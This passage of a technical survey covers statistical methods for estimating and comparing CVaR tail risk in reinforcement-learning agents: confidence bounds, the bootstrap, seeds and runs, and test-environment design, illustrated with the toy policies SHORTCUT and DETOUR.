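For some distributions the bias shrinks much more slowly. Bourigault and colleagues assume that the tail cutoff falls strictly within the range of cumulative probability covered by a single return, and warn that the normal approximation can fail when the cutoff falls on the boundary between two returns. SHORTCUT at α = 0.001 is on such a boundary. Its true CVaR is −990 and no estimate can be lower, but the estimate is higher whenever fewer than one rollout in a thousand ends in catastrophe. Even with 100,000 rollouts, the average estimate is about −950.

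### One hundred rollouts of SHORTCUT

At α = 0.1 SHORTCUT's cutoff is nowhere near a boundary. If $k$ of the n rollouts end in catastrophe, and $k$ is at most αn, the estimate is

$$10 - 10{,}000\,\frac{k}{n} .$$

On average $k/n$ is 0.001 and the estimate is 0, which is correct, but no single evaluation of 100 rollouts gives an estimate close to 0. With probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905, the evaluation contains no catastrophe and the estimate is 10. With probability 0.09 it contains one and the estimate is −90. With probability 0.005 it contains two or more and the estimate is −190 or lower. About nine evaluators in ten would therefore wrongly conclude that SHORTCUT has a better tail than DETOUR, whose CVaR is 8.

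The standard error follows from the formula above. The shortfall is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 999, and

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{999}}{0.1\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{316}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The standard error is 32 points for 100 rollouts, 3.2 for 10,000 and 1 for about 100,000. But an evaluator whose 100 rollouts all returned 10 could not calculate it from that sample, because the shortfalls have no variance and the estimated standard error is therefore zero.

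An evaluator needs 2,995 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe, because $0.999^n$ must be at most 0.05. With that many rollouts, the CVaR estimate is still imprecise, with a standard error of 5.8. The ranking is already fairly secure, because a single catastrophe lowers the estimate to 6.7, below DETOUR's 8. Ranking two policies can therefore take far fewer rollouts than estimating the CVaR of either one precisely.

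For disasters like this one, the number of rollouts needed depends little on α. The catastrophe lowers CVaR by $p/\alpha$ times its size, and the standard error also has α in its denominator, so α cancels in the relative error. That error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of catastrophes in the sample. Estimating the drop in CVaR to within 20% (one standard error) takes about 25 catastrophes, or 25,000 rollouts of SHORTCUT, at any α comfortably above 0.001. Estimating the drop in the mean takes just as many, as one would expect from Proposition 2 of Bourigault and colleagues.

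People planning an evaluation usually estimate the variance from a pilot and put it into the sample-size formula, but a small pilot can mislead them. After a clean pilot of 100 rollouts of SHORTCUT, the formula gives zero additional rollouts. Bourigault and colleagues had a version of this problem in their first experiments with language models, where pilots led their method to put too few samples where they were needed.

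### Why the bootstrap does not help

The bootstrap is a popular way to put an interval around a statistic when there is no convenient formula for one. The evaluator draws many new samples of size n, with replacement, from the n observed returns, computes CVaR for each, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

If the original sample has no catastrophe, none of the new samples can have one, no matter how many are drawn. Every resampled CVaR for SHORTCUT is then 10, so the 95% interval runs from 10 to 10. This happens in 90% of evaluations with 100 rollouts and 37% of those with 1,000, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true value at most 10% and 63% of the time, respectively.

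The bootstrap interval is much better when the data include a single catastrophe. With one catastrophe among 1,000 rollouts, the number in each bootstrap resample varies, mostly between zero and three, and the interval runs from −20 to 10, which contains the true value of 0. The bootstrap is reasonable once a sample includes a fair number of catastrophes, but an evaluator who has seen none cannot tell from the interval whether the agent ever has them.

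### The rule of three

A clean sample does say something about how frequent the catastrophe can be. If its probability is $p$, then n independent rollouts are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. A 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability has dropped to 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 rollouts without a catastrophe, the evaluator can claim only that catastrophes happen in fewer than 3% of episodes, a bound thirty times SHORTCUT's actual rate. Claiming a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such rollouts. If catastrophes occur, the 3 in the rule rises to 4.7 for one catastrophe, 6.3 for two and 17 for ten.

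The evaluator has to fix the number of rollouts, n, in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every catastrophe will eventually get 3,000 clean rollouts in a row from any policy that does not always fail.

If the size of a catastrophe is known, an upper bound $p_{\max}$ on its probability gives a lower bound on CVaR. For a policy that returns 10 except in a catastrophe that lowers the return by 1,000 points, CVaR at 0.1 is at least 10 − 10,000 × $p_{\max}$. This lower bound is −285 after 100 rollouts without a catastrophe and 0 after 3,000.

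### Confidence bounds with a guarantee

Most agents have more than two possible returns. For the general case, statisticians have derived bounds on CVaR that hold with a stated probability at every sample size, without a normal approximation. Most of the papers deal with losses, but the bounds below are restated for returns. For returns, a safety claim needs the lower bound, because it limits how bad the true CVaR could be.

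Brown (2007) gave the first such bound in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, showing that for bounded variables the chance of a given error in the estimate falls exponentially with n. According to *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020), the proof covers only continuous distributions, and in one direction the bound widens too fast as α shrinks. Wang and Gao corrected the dependence on α in 2010. SHORTCUT's returns are not continuous, so Brown's theorem does not strictly apply to them, but *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* proves bounds of the same kind for any bounded variable.

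To compare some later bounds, suppose that an evaluator runs 10,000 rollouts of SHORTCUT and sees ten catastrophes, exactly the expected number. The CVaR estimates then equal the true values, 0 at α = 0.1 and −90 at α = 0.01. The evaluator knows that every return lies between −990 and 10 and wants a 95% lower confidence bound on CVaR.

**Moving probability to the worst return.** The bound from Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 95% probability, the true chance of a return at or below any given level exceeds the share in the sample by no more than

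$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} ,$$

at all levels at once. Here ε is 0.0122. The worst distribution compatible with the sample takes that much probability away from the best returns and puts it on the worst possible return. The evaluator computes the CVaR of this distribution. In the example, −990 ends up with probability 0.001 + 0.0122 = 0.0132, and CVaR at 0.1 is −122. If ε is larger than α, the whole tail sits at −990 and the bound is worthless. At 95% confidence, avoiding this takes at least 150 rollouts for α = 0.1 and 15,000 for α = 0.01.

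This bound depends heavily on the worst possible return, even if no one has observed it. If the evaluator could rule out only returns below −9,990, the same 10,000 rollouts would give a bound of −1,224. The published paper mistakenly claimed, in effect, that the bound did not depend on the worst possible return. Thomas (2020) corrected this to the best possible return in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. Thomas also notes that the margin grows with 1/α, whereas that of Brown's corresponding bound grows with $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so neither bound is always tighter.

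**An explicit exponential bound.** *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) gives constants that an evaluator can use directly. If $x$ is the error as a fraction of half the range of the returns, the estimate is too high by $x$ or more with probability at most

$$3\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\alpha n\, x^2}{9 + 1.6x}\Big).$$

Setting this to 0.05 with αn = 1,000 gives $x$ = 0.195. Half the range is 500 points, so the margin is 98 points. The margin grows roughly with $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and is still usable at α = 0.01, where Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is not.

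Both margins depend mainly on the range of possible returns, so they are nearly as wide for a policy that rarely loses anything as for one that often does. Mhammedi and colleagues replaced the range under the square root with the CVaR of the loss, which makes the bound tighter when losses are small. In SHORTCUT's worst tenth, the average loss is only 1% of the range, so the lower bound improves to −16.

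**Betting on the shortfall.** It is also possible to avoid special CVaR inequalities. Since CVaR is a maximum over $q$, any fixed threshold gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \ge q - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(q-X)_+\big]}{\alpha} .$$

An upper confidence limit on the mean shortfall is therefore enough, provided that the evaluator chose $q$ before seeing the data. In the example, $q$ = 10 is a natural choice. Any method for estimating the mean of a bounded variable that gives such a limit will work, and some of the best use betting. To test whether the mean shortfall could be as large as $m$, the evaluator imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on every rollout that the shortfall will be below $m$, at odds that would be fair if the mean were $m$. Fair bets have no expected profit, so if the mean is $m$, the chance of ending with 20 dollars or more is at most one in 20. The evaluator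 rejects every $m$ for which the gambler ends with at least 20 dollars.

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) describes this construction, credits it to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, and notes that particular bets give older intervals such as Hoeffding's as special cases. The rule of three is also a special case, in which the gambler stakes everything on there being no shortfall. After n clean rollouts, the gambler has $(1-m)^{-n}$ dollars, which reaches 20 exactly when $m$ (as a fraction of the range) is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This gambler loses everything at the first full-sized catastrophe, so smaller bets are better when the evaluator expects a few catastrophes. With bets set in advance for a sample of 10,000, the lower bound is −10.

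| 95% lower bound after 10 catastrophes in 10,000 rollouts | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | −122 | −990 |
| *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms* | −98 | −410 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | −16 | −303 |
| Betting on the shortfall | −10 | −188 |
| Exact count, if only 10 and −990 are possible | −7 | −160 |
| Normal approximation, no guarantee | −5 | −142 |
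| True CVaR | 0 | −90 |

Thomas and Learned-Miller's method would need about 150 times as many rollouts to reduce its margin at α = 0.1 from 122 points to the betting bound's 10. The example favours betting because it has only two possible returns, and almost every rollout has a shortfall of exactly zero. In their experiments, Thomas and Learned-Miller found that their bounds were usually tighter than Brown's. Still, betting on the shortfall looks like the better default for rare disasters with a known worst return.

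Recent work has not much changed how many plain rollouts are needed. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still calls Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds the state of the art. It derives them as a special case of a wider family, which covers samples from a substitute distribution whose distance from the true one has a known limit. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) applies bounds of this sort to policy evaluation. An evaluator with a fast approximate simulator could benefit, but the figures in the first row of the table still apply to samples from the environment itself.

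In the betting method, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is also at most one in 20. An evaluator can therefore check the bound after every rollout and stop as soon as it is good enough, which the other methods in the table do not allow. Betting strategies designed for an unlimited sequence can be wasteful when the number of samples has a fixed limit, and *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) looks for bets suited to that limit.

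### When the worst return is unknown

All the guaranteed bounds in the table need a lowest possible return. Without one, the evaluator has to assume something else about the tail. Suppose 10,000 rollouts all return 10. A policy that returns 10 except for a one-in-a-million catastrophe would produce that sample 99% of the time. If the catastrophe returned −1 billion, CVaR at 0.1 would be about −9,990, and a worse catastrophe could make it arbitrarily low. The sample can't rule out such a policy, so no finite lower bound on CVaR can be valid for every possible distribution.

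In reinforcement learning, the evaluator can often calculate a floor on the return. If no step earns less than −1 and an episode has at most 1,000 steps, the return cannot fall below −1,000. Such floors tend to be far below any return the agent could really get, which makes the bounds computed from them loose.

The alternative is to assume that the tail is light. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gives the first bounds for unbounded variables, assuming that the tails thin out at least as fast as those of a normal distribution (sub-Gaussian) or an exponential one (sub-exponential). Its VaR bounds need no such assumption, because VaR does not depend on how bad the returns beyond it are. The CVaR result is of limited use in a safety evaluation. It covers only continuous distributions, and it contains constants that depend on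 the unknown density of returns near VaR. It also bounds the chance that the estimate overstates the risk, whereas a safety claim needs a bound on the chance that the estimate understates it.

Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, removed several of these restrictions by using the Wasserstein distance between the sample's distribution and the true one. The error in CVaR is at most this distance divided by α. For returns, the distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. With 100 clean rollouts of SHORTCUT, the curves differ by 0.001 over a stretch of 1,000 points, so the area is 1 and the error at α = 0.1 is at most 10. The actual error is exactly 10, since the estimate is 10 and the true CVaR is 0. Known results on how fast the distance shrinks then give bounds on CVaR in both directions. These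 bounds have an unspecified constant in the exponent, so they can be used to compare rates but not to compute an interval.

Mhammedi and colleagues give bounds with explicit constants for both kinds of light tail. The margin in these bounds grows with $1/\alpha$, and they conjecture that it could grow with $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ instead, as it can for bounded variables.

A CVaR estimate needs more rollouts when returns have heavier tails. Under a condition that allows infinite variance, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* gives an error bound for averages that shrinks as $n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for heavier tails. At λ = 0.5, halving this bound takes eight times as many samples rather than the usual four. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) obtains exponential bounds for heavy tails by truncating the samples,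 which seems ill-suited to an evaluation meant to measure extreme returns.

Whatever the evaluator assumes about the tail, they still have to consider disasters that the sample does not contain. A sub-Gaussian bound requires a value for the spread of the returns, and an evaluator who estimates it from 100 disaster-free rollouts of SHORTCUT will get zero. A lower bound on the return calculated from the reward function is cruder, but other people can check it.

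### Sample sizes

The table below applies to policies like SHORTCUT, which return 10 except in a catastrophe that costs 1,000 points. For a standard error of $s$ points, the formula is

$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1{,}000}{\alpha s}\right)^{2} .$$

For very rare catastrophes, the formula can give so few rollouts that the sample would almost certainly contain no catastrophe. At α = 0.1 and $p$ = 0.0001, for example, it gives 100 rollouts for a standard error of 10 points. In such cases, the table instead gives the number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. The last column is for a standard error equal to a tenth of the amount by which the catastrophe lowers CVaR, so it depends only on $p$. Figures are rounded.

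| α | p | True CVaR | 95% chance of one catastrophe | Standard error of 10 points | Standard error of 1 point | Standard error of 10% of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −90 | 300 | 9,900 | 990,000 | 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 9 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | −90 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
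| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

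## Comparing agents across rollouts and training runs

The sample sizes above apply to a single policy, but papers on risk-sensitive agents usually make claims about an algorithm, which produces a different policy in each training run. An evaluator may therefore want to know how bad one policy's worst rollouts are, or how bad the algorithm's worst policies are. More rollouts of the same policy help answer only the first question.

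### Ten runs, one of them bad

Suppose a researcher trains an algorithm ten times. Each policy, like SHORTCUT, returns 10 without a crash and −990 with one, but crashes more often than SHORTCUT does. Nine policies crash in 1% of rollouts and the tenth crashes in 30%. Each of the nine has a mean return of 0 and a CVaR of −90 at α = 0.1. The tenth has a mean return of −290 and a CVaR of −990, because its worst 10% of rollouts are all crashes.

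There are at least three ways to turn these ten policies into one tail figure:

| Calculation at α = 0.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten per-run CVaRs | −180 |
| CVaR of the ten per-run means | −290 |
| CVaR of all rollouts pooled | −380 |

The average of the per-run CVaRs is (9 × (−90) − 990) / 10 = −180. The worst tenth of ten runs is a single run, so the CVaR of the per-run means is the tenth policy's mean. Pooling the rollouts gives a crash rate of (9 × 0.01 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.039 and a CVaR of 10 − (0.039 / 0.1) × 1,000 = −380. An author could call any of these numbers "the algorithm's CVaR".

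A split like this occurs in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026), which trained agents to decide when to exercise a financial option, with ten possible dates and ten training seeds per method. In one configuration with 20 assets, a standard policy-gradient method for CVaR had an average per-run CVaR of 32.2 at α = 0.2. Three of its ten runs learned to exercise the option almost immediately, for a payoff of 10. The other seven must have averaged about 41.7, almost the same as the best method's 42.0. The reported standard deviation of 14.6 fits two tight clusters at these values, so none of the ten policies had a CVaR near 32.

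### Why the pooled figure is the lowest

The pooled CVaR is never above the average of the per-run CVaRs. The proof uses the form of CVaR as a maximum over thresholds. Let $X_i$ be the return of run $i$'s policy and $C_i$ its CVaR, and let all $m$ runs contribute equally to the pool. For any threshold $q$, the average shortfall in the pool is the average of the runs' shortfalls, so

$$q - \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[(q-X_i)_+\big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Big\{ q - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(q-X_i)_+\big]\Big\} \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m C_i .$$

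The inequality holds because $C_i$ is the largest value the expression in braces can take for run $i$. It holds for every $q$, including the one that maximises the left-hand side and makes it equal to the pooled CVaR. The two figures are equal only if the same threshold is best for every run.

In the example, the best threshold is 10 for both the pool and the nine good runs. At that threshold, the expression in braces is −90 for each good run and −2,990 for the bad run. The bad run's own best threshold is −990, where the expression is also −990. The difference of 2,000 points for the bad run, averaged over the ten runs, accounts for the 200 points between −180 and −380.

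The pooled CVaR is also never above the CVaR of the per-run means, because replacing a run's returns with their mean never increases the average shortfall. The average of the per-run CVaRs can be above or below the CVaR of the per-run means. For example, ten identical runs of BUMPY have an average CVaR of −0.8, but the CVaR of their means is 8.92.

An evaluator who pools rollouts to reduce small-sample bias also changes what they are estimating, unless all the runs have the same return distribution.

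### Which figure to use

Someone who has chosen a policy to deploy needs that policy's CVaR, estimated from fresh rollouts. The other nine runs no longer matter. In the example, its CVaR is either −90 or −990, and none of the three figures in the table is close to both.

The pooled figure suits someone who will train the algorithm once more and deploy the resulting policy without testing it. The next episode then depends on two random draws, first of a policy and then of a rollout, and the pooled rollouts follow the same distribution. The pooled figure also suits an operator whose vehicles each carry a policy from a different run.

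For comparing algorithms, the average of the per-run CVaRs is the better main figure, since it measures the tail of a typical run's policy and keeps one bad run from supplying all the worst returns. But it should come with the individual per-run values, or at least the worst one, because an average of −180 could also come from ten identical policies that crash in 1.9% of rollouts.

### The metrics of Chan and colleagues

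*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of metrics that separate runs from rollouts, and later papers have adopted them. It measures dispersion with the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and risk with CVaR. Each is applied along three axes, which gives six combinations, one of which contains two metrics.

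| | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes between evaluations | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of the drop from the best performance so far |
| Across training runs | Interquartile range of the runs' performance | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
| Across rollouts of a trained policy | Interquartile range of the returns | CVaR of the returns |

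In the ten-run example, risk across training runs is −290, and risk across rollouts is −90 for nine policies and −990 for the tenth. Terminology varies between papers. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) uses "policy reproducibility" for the spread of one policy's returns, whereas Chan and colleagues use "reproducibility" for variation across runs as well.

Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 30 runs per algorithm and task. They evaluated the last policy from each run with 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps. They also analysed published training data for four agents on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. Because scores on different tasks are not comparable, they ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks.

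A permutation test assesses whether two algorithms really differ. If the algorithms were equivalent, it would not matter which of them produced which run. The test shuffles the runs between the two algorithms many times, recomputes the difference in average rank each time, and counts how often a shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

On the robot tasks, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training but did relatively poorly on the reliability metrics after learning. On Atari, the Rainbow agent had a significantly higher median than the risk-neutral version of Dabney and colleagues' quantile network, but the quantile network did better on many of the reliability metrics, in some cases significantly.

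These rankings don't establish that SAC's worst rollouts were worse than those of weaker algorithms. Chan and colleagues recommend dividing the after-learning metrics by the algorithm's median performance. An agent with a median of 100 and a CVaR of 60 then scores 0.6, and an agent with a median of 20 and a CVaR of 15 scores 0.75. The second agent ranks as more reliable, although its worst rollouts average 45 points lower. The results also cover only fairly common failures because the number of rollouts is small. By the exact version of the rule of three, 30 rollouts of a policy without a crash rule out only crash rates above 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

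### An application to cyber defence

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used these metrics to evaluate agents that defend simulated computer networks. They trained 25 runs for each setting, tested every policy for 1,000 episodes and set α to 0.05. Their score is the average number of compromised machines, so lower scores are better and the worst outcomes are in the upper tail. They compared the dense rewards customary in the field, which penalise every compromised machine and some defensive actions, with sparse rewards, such as 1 for every step in which no machine is compromised.

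Their results for this sparse reward include a real case like the ten-run example. On a network of 50 machines where the defender moves first, 23 of the 25 runs learned to keep every machine safe. The average score over all 25 was 1.36, so the other two policies must have left an average of about 17 machines compromised. The reported tail score for this move order is only 0.28 averaged over five network sizes, so the tail score for the 50-machine network cannot be much above 1.4.

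The paper's formula defines the tail score as the CVaR of the per-run means, which would be at least 17 for the 50-machine network. The published figure is lower, so it must be an average of per-run tails, as the accompanying description suggests. Averaging obscures the two failed runs, and someone training a single defender would have had about an 8% chance of such a failure.

In a second simulator with a more realistic network, agents trained with the same algorithm had a slightly better average score with the sparse reward than with the simulator's standard reward (1.29 against 1.41, where lower is better), but a worse tail score (3.11 against 2.02). Bates and colleagues conclude that suitable sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies, but their tail scores support this in the first simulator and not in the second.

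### Resampling runs before rollouts

Suppose the researcher with the ten policies runs 1,000 rollouts of each and bootstraps the pool of 10,000. The pooled CVaR is −380, with a bootstrap standard error of about 19 points. If the algorithm produces a bad policy one time in ten, however, the true standard error is around 275 points, because another set of ten runs could easily contain no bad policy or two of them, which would make the pooled CVaR about −90 or −670.

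A hierarchical bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Draw ten runs at random, with replacement, from the ten runs.
2. For each run drawn, draw 1,000 returns with replacement from that run's own rollouts.
3. Compute the CVaR of each run drawn, and average the ten values.
4. Repeat many times and report the range of the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare two algorithms, the evaluator repeatedly resamples each algorithm's training runs, then the rollouts within each run, and records the difference in estimated tail performance each time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for agents that operate ordinary software, with test scenarios instead of training runs as the top level, and warns that resampling only the rollouts gives intervals that greatly understate the uncertainty.

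Even the hierarchical bootstrap only resamples existing runs, so it can't account for bad runs if training happened to produce none. If one run in ten is bad on average, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all be good and a 35% chance that ten will. The reasoning behind the rule of three applies to runs as well as rollouts, so ten good runs rule out only bad-run rates above 26%, at 95% confidence.

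Reinforcement-learning studies commonly use five or fewer runs, which is too few to estimate even the mean reliably. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes an experiment in which Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that, on a popular Atari benchmark, bootstrap intervals for the mean score on one task need at least 20 to 30 runs to approach their nominal 95% coverage.

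A permutation test has a similar limit. With three runs per algorithm, the six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. Lim and Malik's result on Asterix used three seeds, so it could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold in such a test, however large the difference.

### Dividing the budget between runs and rollouts

*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a formula for the variance of an average over training runs, environments and rollouts. With a single environment, and applied to the average CVaR of $m$ runs with $n$ rollouts each, it becomes

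$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m} + \frac{V}{mn} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the variance of the true CVaR from run to run and $V/n$ is the average sampling variance of one run's estimate. More rollouts shrink only the second term.

In the example, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 270 points and $V$ is about 891,000. With ten runs of 100 rollouts each, the standard error is 90 points. Increasing the rollouts per run tenfold reduces it to 86, while increasing the number of runs tenfold reduces it to 29.

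Training runs cost far more than rollouts, of course. If a run costs $c_T$ and a rollout costs $c_R$, the variance for a fixed budget is smallest at

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{V}{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}\cdot\frac{c_T}{c_R}} .$$

If a training run uses as much of the budget as 10,000 rollouts, the formula gives about 350 rollouts per run in the example, and the rest of the budget should go into more runs. The formula does not account for the small-sample bias of CVaR estimates, so $n$ must also be large enough to estimate each run's CVaR reliably. A deployer who has already chosen a policy should use all the rollouts to evaluate that policy.

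Before spending money on more runs, an evaluator can check whether the existing runs differ by more than rollout noise. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) does this for robot-arm policies with an exact test of whether all seeds share one success rate. In one comparison, one seed succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the other three succeeded every time. If the seeds were equally good, three failures in 40 attempts would all come from the same seed about 5% of the time, so one result like this is expected among 20 such tests.

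### Giving both agents the same hazards

Two agents tested on different random episodes may differ because one of them met more ice. Evaluators can remove this source of noise by reusing the same environment randomness, so that both agents face the same starting positions, traffic and weather. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that for $n$ pairs the variance of the estimated difference falls by

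$$\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0) ,$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the two agents' results on the same seed. If the results are negatively correlated, pairing makes the comparison noisier.

Testing both policies on the same scenarios can make a comparison much more precise when crashes are rare. Suppose that policy A crashes in 1% of scenarios, and policy B crashes in the same scenarios and in another 0.2%. With the usual returns of 10 without a crash and −990 with one, their CVaRs at α = 0.1 are −90 and −110. With 10,000 separate rollouts of each policy, the 20-point difference has a standard error of 15 points. If both policies face the same 10,000 scenarios, the standard error falls to 4.5 points because the shared crashes cancel out. This only works if the simulator draws its hazards from a separate random stream. Otherwise, the policies face different hazards as soon as their actions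 differ.

Agents can also share training seeds, though the benefit is less predictable. Sharma trained a simulated government with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds. In one comparison, the effect on a measure of wealth inequality had a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis paired runs by seed, and from −0.097 to 0.018 when it treated them as independent. The two versions differed in one policy instrument and tended to settle into the same fiscal regime on the same seed. Two algorithms with different networks or loss functions may share little beyond the seed number.

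When there are several runs per algorithm, a sensible design tests the first run of each algorithm on one set of scenarios, the second run of each on another set, and so on. If every run were tested on the same scenarios, a set with unusually many icy ones would affect all the runs, and averaging over them would not remove the error. The bootstrap must then resample runs in pairs, one from each algorithm, and use the same resampled scenarios for both runs in a pair.

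### Correcting for multiple tests

If there are no real differences between agents, comparing them on 24 tasks at a 5% significance level can be expected to produce one or two false positives. Chan and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant and remains valid when the tests are related.

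Jeong and Hong report that their method had the highest average CVaR in all 24 option-exercise configurations. Its advantage over its closest rival, the method from *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), was significant in five. They acknowledge that the p-values are uncorrected. Three of the five are among the 12 configurations with unequal asset volatilities, where the smallest p-value is 0.0052. A Bonferroni correction for just those 12 tests requires 0.0042, so all three would no longer be significant. The consistent direction of the differences is some evidence for the new method, but the 24 configurations are variants of one task and are far from independent.

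### Attributing the gain to the risk objective

Even a well-established gain in CVaR may not come from training on CVaR. The agent with the higher CVaR may also have a larger network, better tuning or some other safety feature. To isolate the effect of the objective, the researcher needs to compare the CVaR-trained agent with a risk-neutral agent that maximises the mean return and has the same architecture, training budget and tuning effort.

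Jeong and Hong trained a risk-neutral agent by replacing the CVaR objective in their own method with the expected payoff, then tested both versions on the same simulated price paths. In the 12 configurations with equal volatilities, the risk-neutral version's CVaR was 6.3 to 11.4 points lower. Their method and its closest rival mostly differed by a fraction of a point. On this task, optimising CVaR mattered more than which of the two better algorithms was used to do it. The training schedule also mattered. When they trained on the target tail level from the start instead of approaching it gradually, all ten runs in one configuration learned to exercise the option immediately.

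Tuning is harder to match across agents than architecture. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compares objectives while keeping everything else unchanged. On one maze task, the success rate over five seeds was 38 ± 7 with the mean and 54 ± 16 with CVaR, and the paper's own objective did better than both. But settings chosen for one objective can put the others at a disadvantage, so each objective should get its own search with the same budget.

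Agents that learn from a fixed dataset often have a second source of caution besides the risk objective, an imitation term that penalizes straying from the actions in the data. *RAMAC* (2025) tests the two separately by training one version with only the imitation term and another with only the CVaR term. The imitation term did much to keep the agent away from actions missing from the data, and the CVaR term improved the lower tail among the remaining actions. Similar tests in *BCPPO* (2026) were less favorable to its penalty on disagreement between the agent's predictions. Removing the penalty changed the balance between return and tail risk differently in each environment, and the paper describes the penalty as an environment-dependent conservative bias.

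A risk-neutral agent trained with a larger crash penalty is another useful baseline. With SHORTCUT's crash rate of 0.001, DETOUR has the higher mean once the penalty is raised from 1,000 points to more than 2,000. If an agent trained on the mean with that larger penalty does as well as the risk-sensitive agent on the original returns, the risk-sensitive algorithm has no added benefit over changing one constant.

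Each of these comparisons should include the mean return as well as CVaR, because a safer policy such as DETOUR can have a lower mean, and a user may or may not want that trade. Jeong and Hong's comparison with the risk-neutral version gives only CVaR, so readers can't tell how much mean return is lost.

The mean also helps to expose agents that are safe because they do nothing. In the configurations where immediate exercise guaranteed a payoff of 10, one of the CVaR methods that Jeong and Hong tested learned to exercise immediately in every run. Its returns had no variance and its CVaR equalled its mean, so it would look perfectly reliable on any measure of spread. Its average stopping time of zero and the much higher CVaR of other methods revealed the problem.

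On a task where acting is dangerous and waiting is penalized only slightly, an inactive agent could have the highest CVaR. Evaluators should therefore include a policy that does nothing as a baseline and report how often each agent completes the task. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* reports both the agent's expected return and how often it takes the safe route in a maze where that route is longer. The same paper describes environments in which policies earned high returns while wandering near the starting point, which made it unclear what risk-averse behaviour would look like there.

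## Test environments with rare catastrophic events

An evaluator can judge an agent's risk aversion only in an environment where it is clear what a risk-averse agent should do. The choice between SHORTCUT and DETOUR meets this condition, because an agent trained on the mean should take the shortcut and an agent trained on CVaR at 0.1 should take the detour. Most published test environments are variations on this choice, with more steps, more noise and less certainty about the right answer.

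### When the mean and CVaR disagree

The environment needs a random event that the agent can avoid, and avoiding it has to cost something. The cost also has to lie in a certain range. Suppose the risky route returns $x$ minus some random damage, and the safe route returns $x - c$, where $c$ is the price of safety. The risky route's mean is $x$ minus the average damage. Its CVaR is $x$ minus the tail damage, meaning the average damage over the worst α-fraction of episodes. The mean therefore favours the risky route and CVaR the safe one exactly when

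$$\text{average damage} < c < \text{tail damage}.$$

For a single event with probability $p$ below α and severity $D$, this becomes

$$pD < c < \frac{pD}{\alpha} .$$

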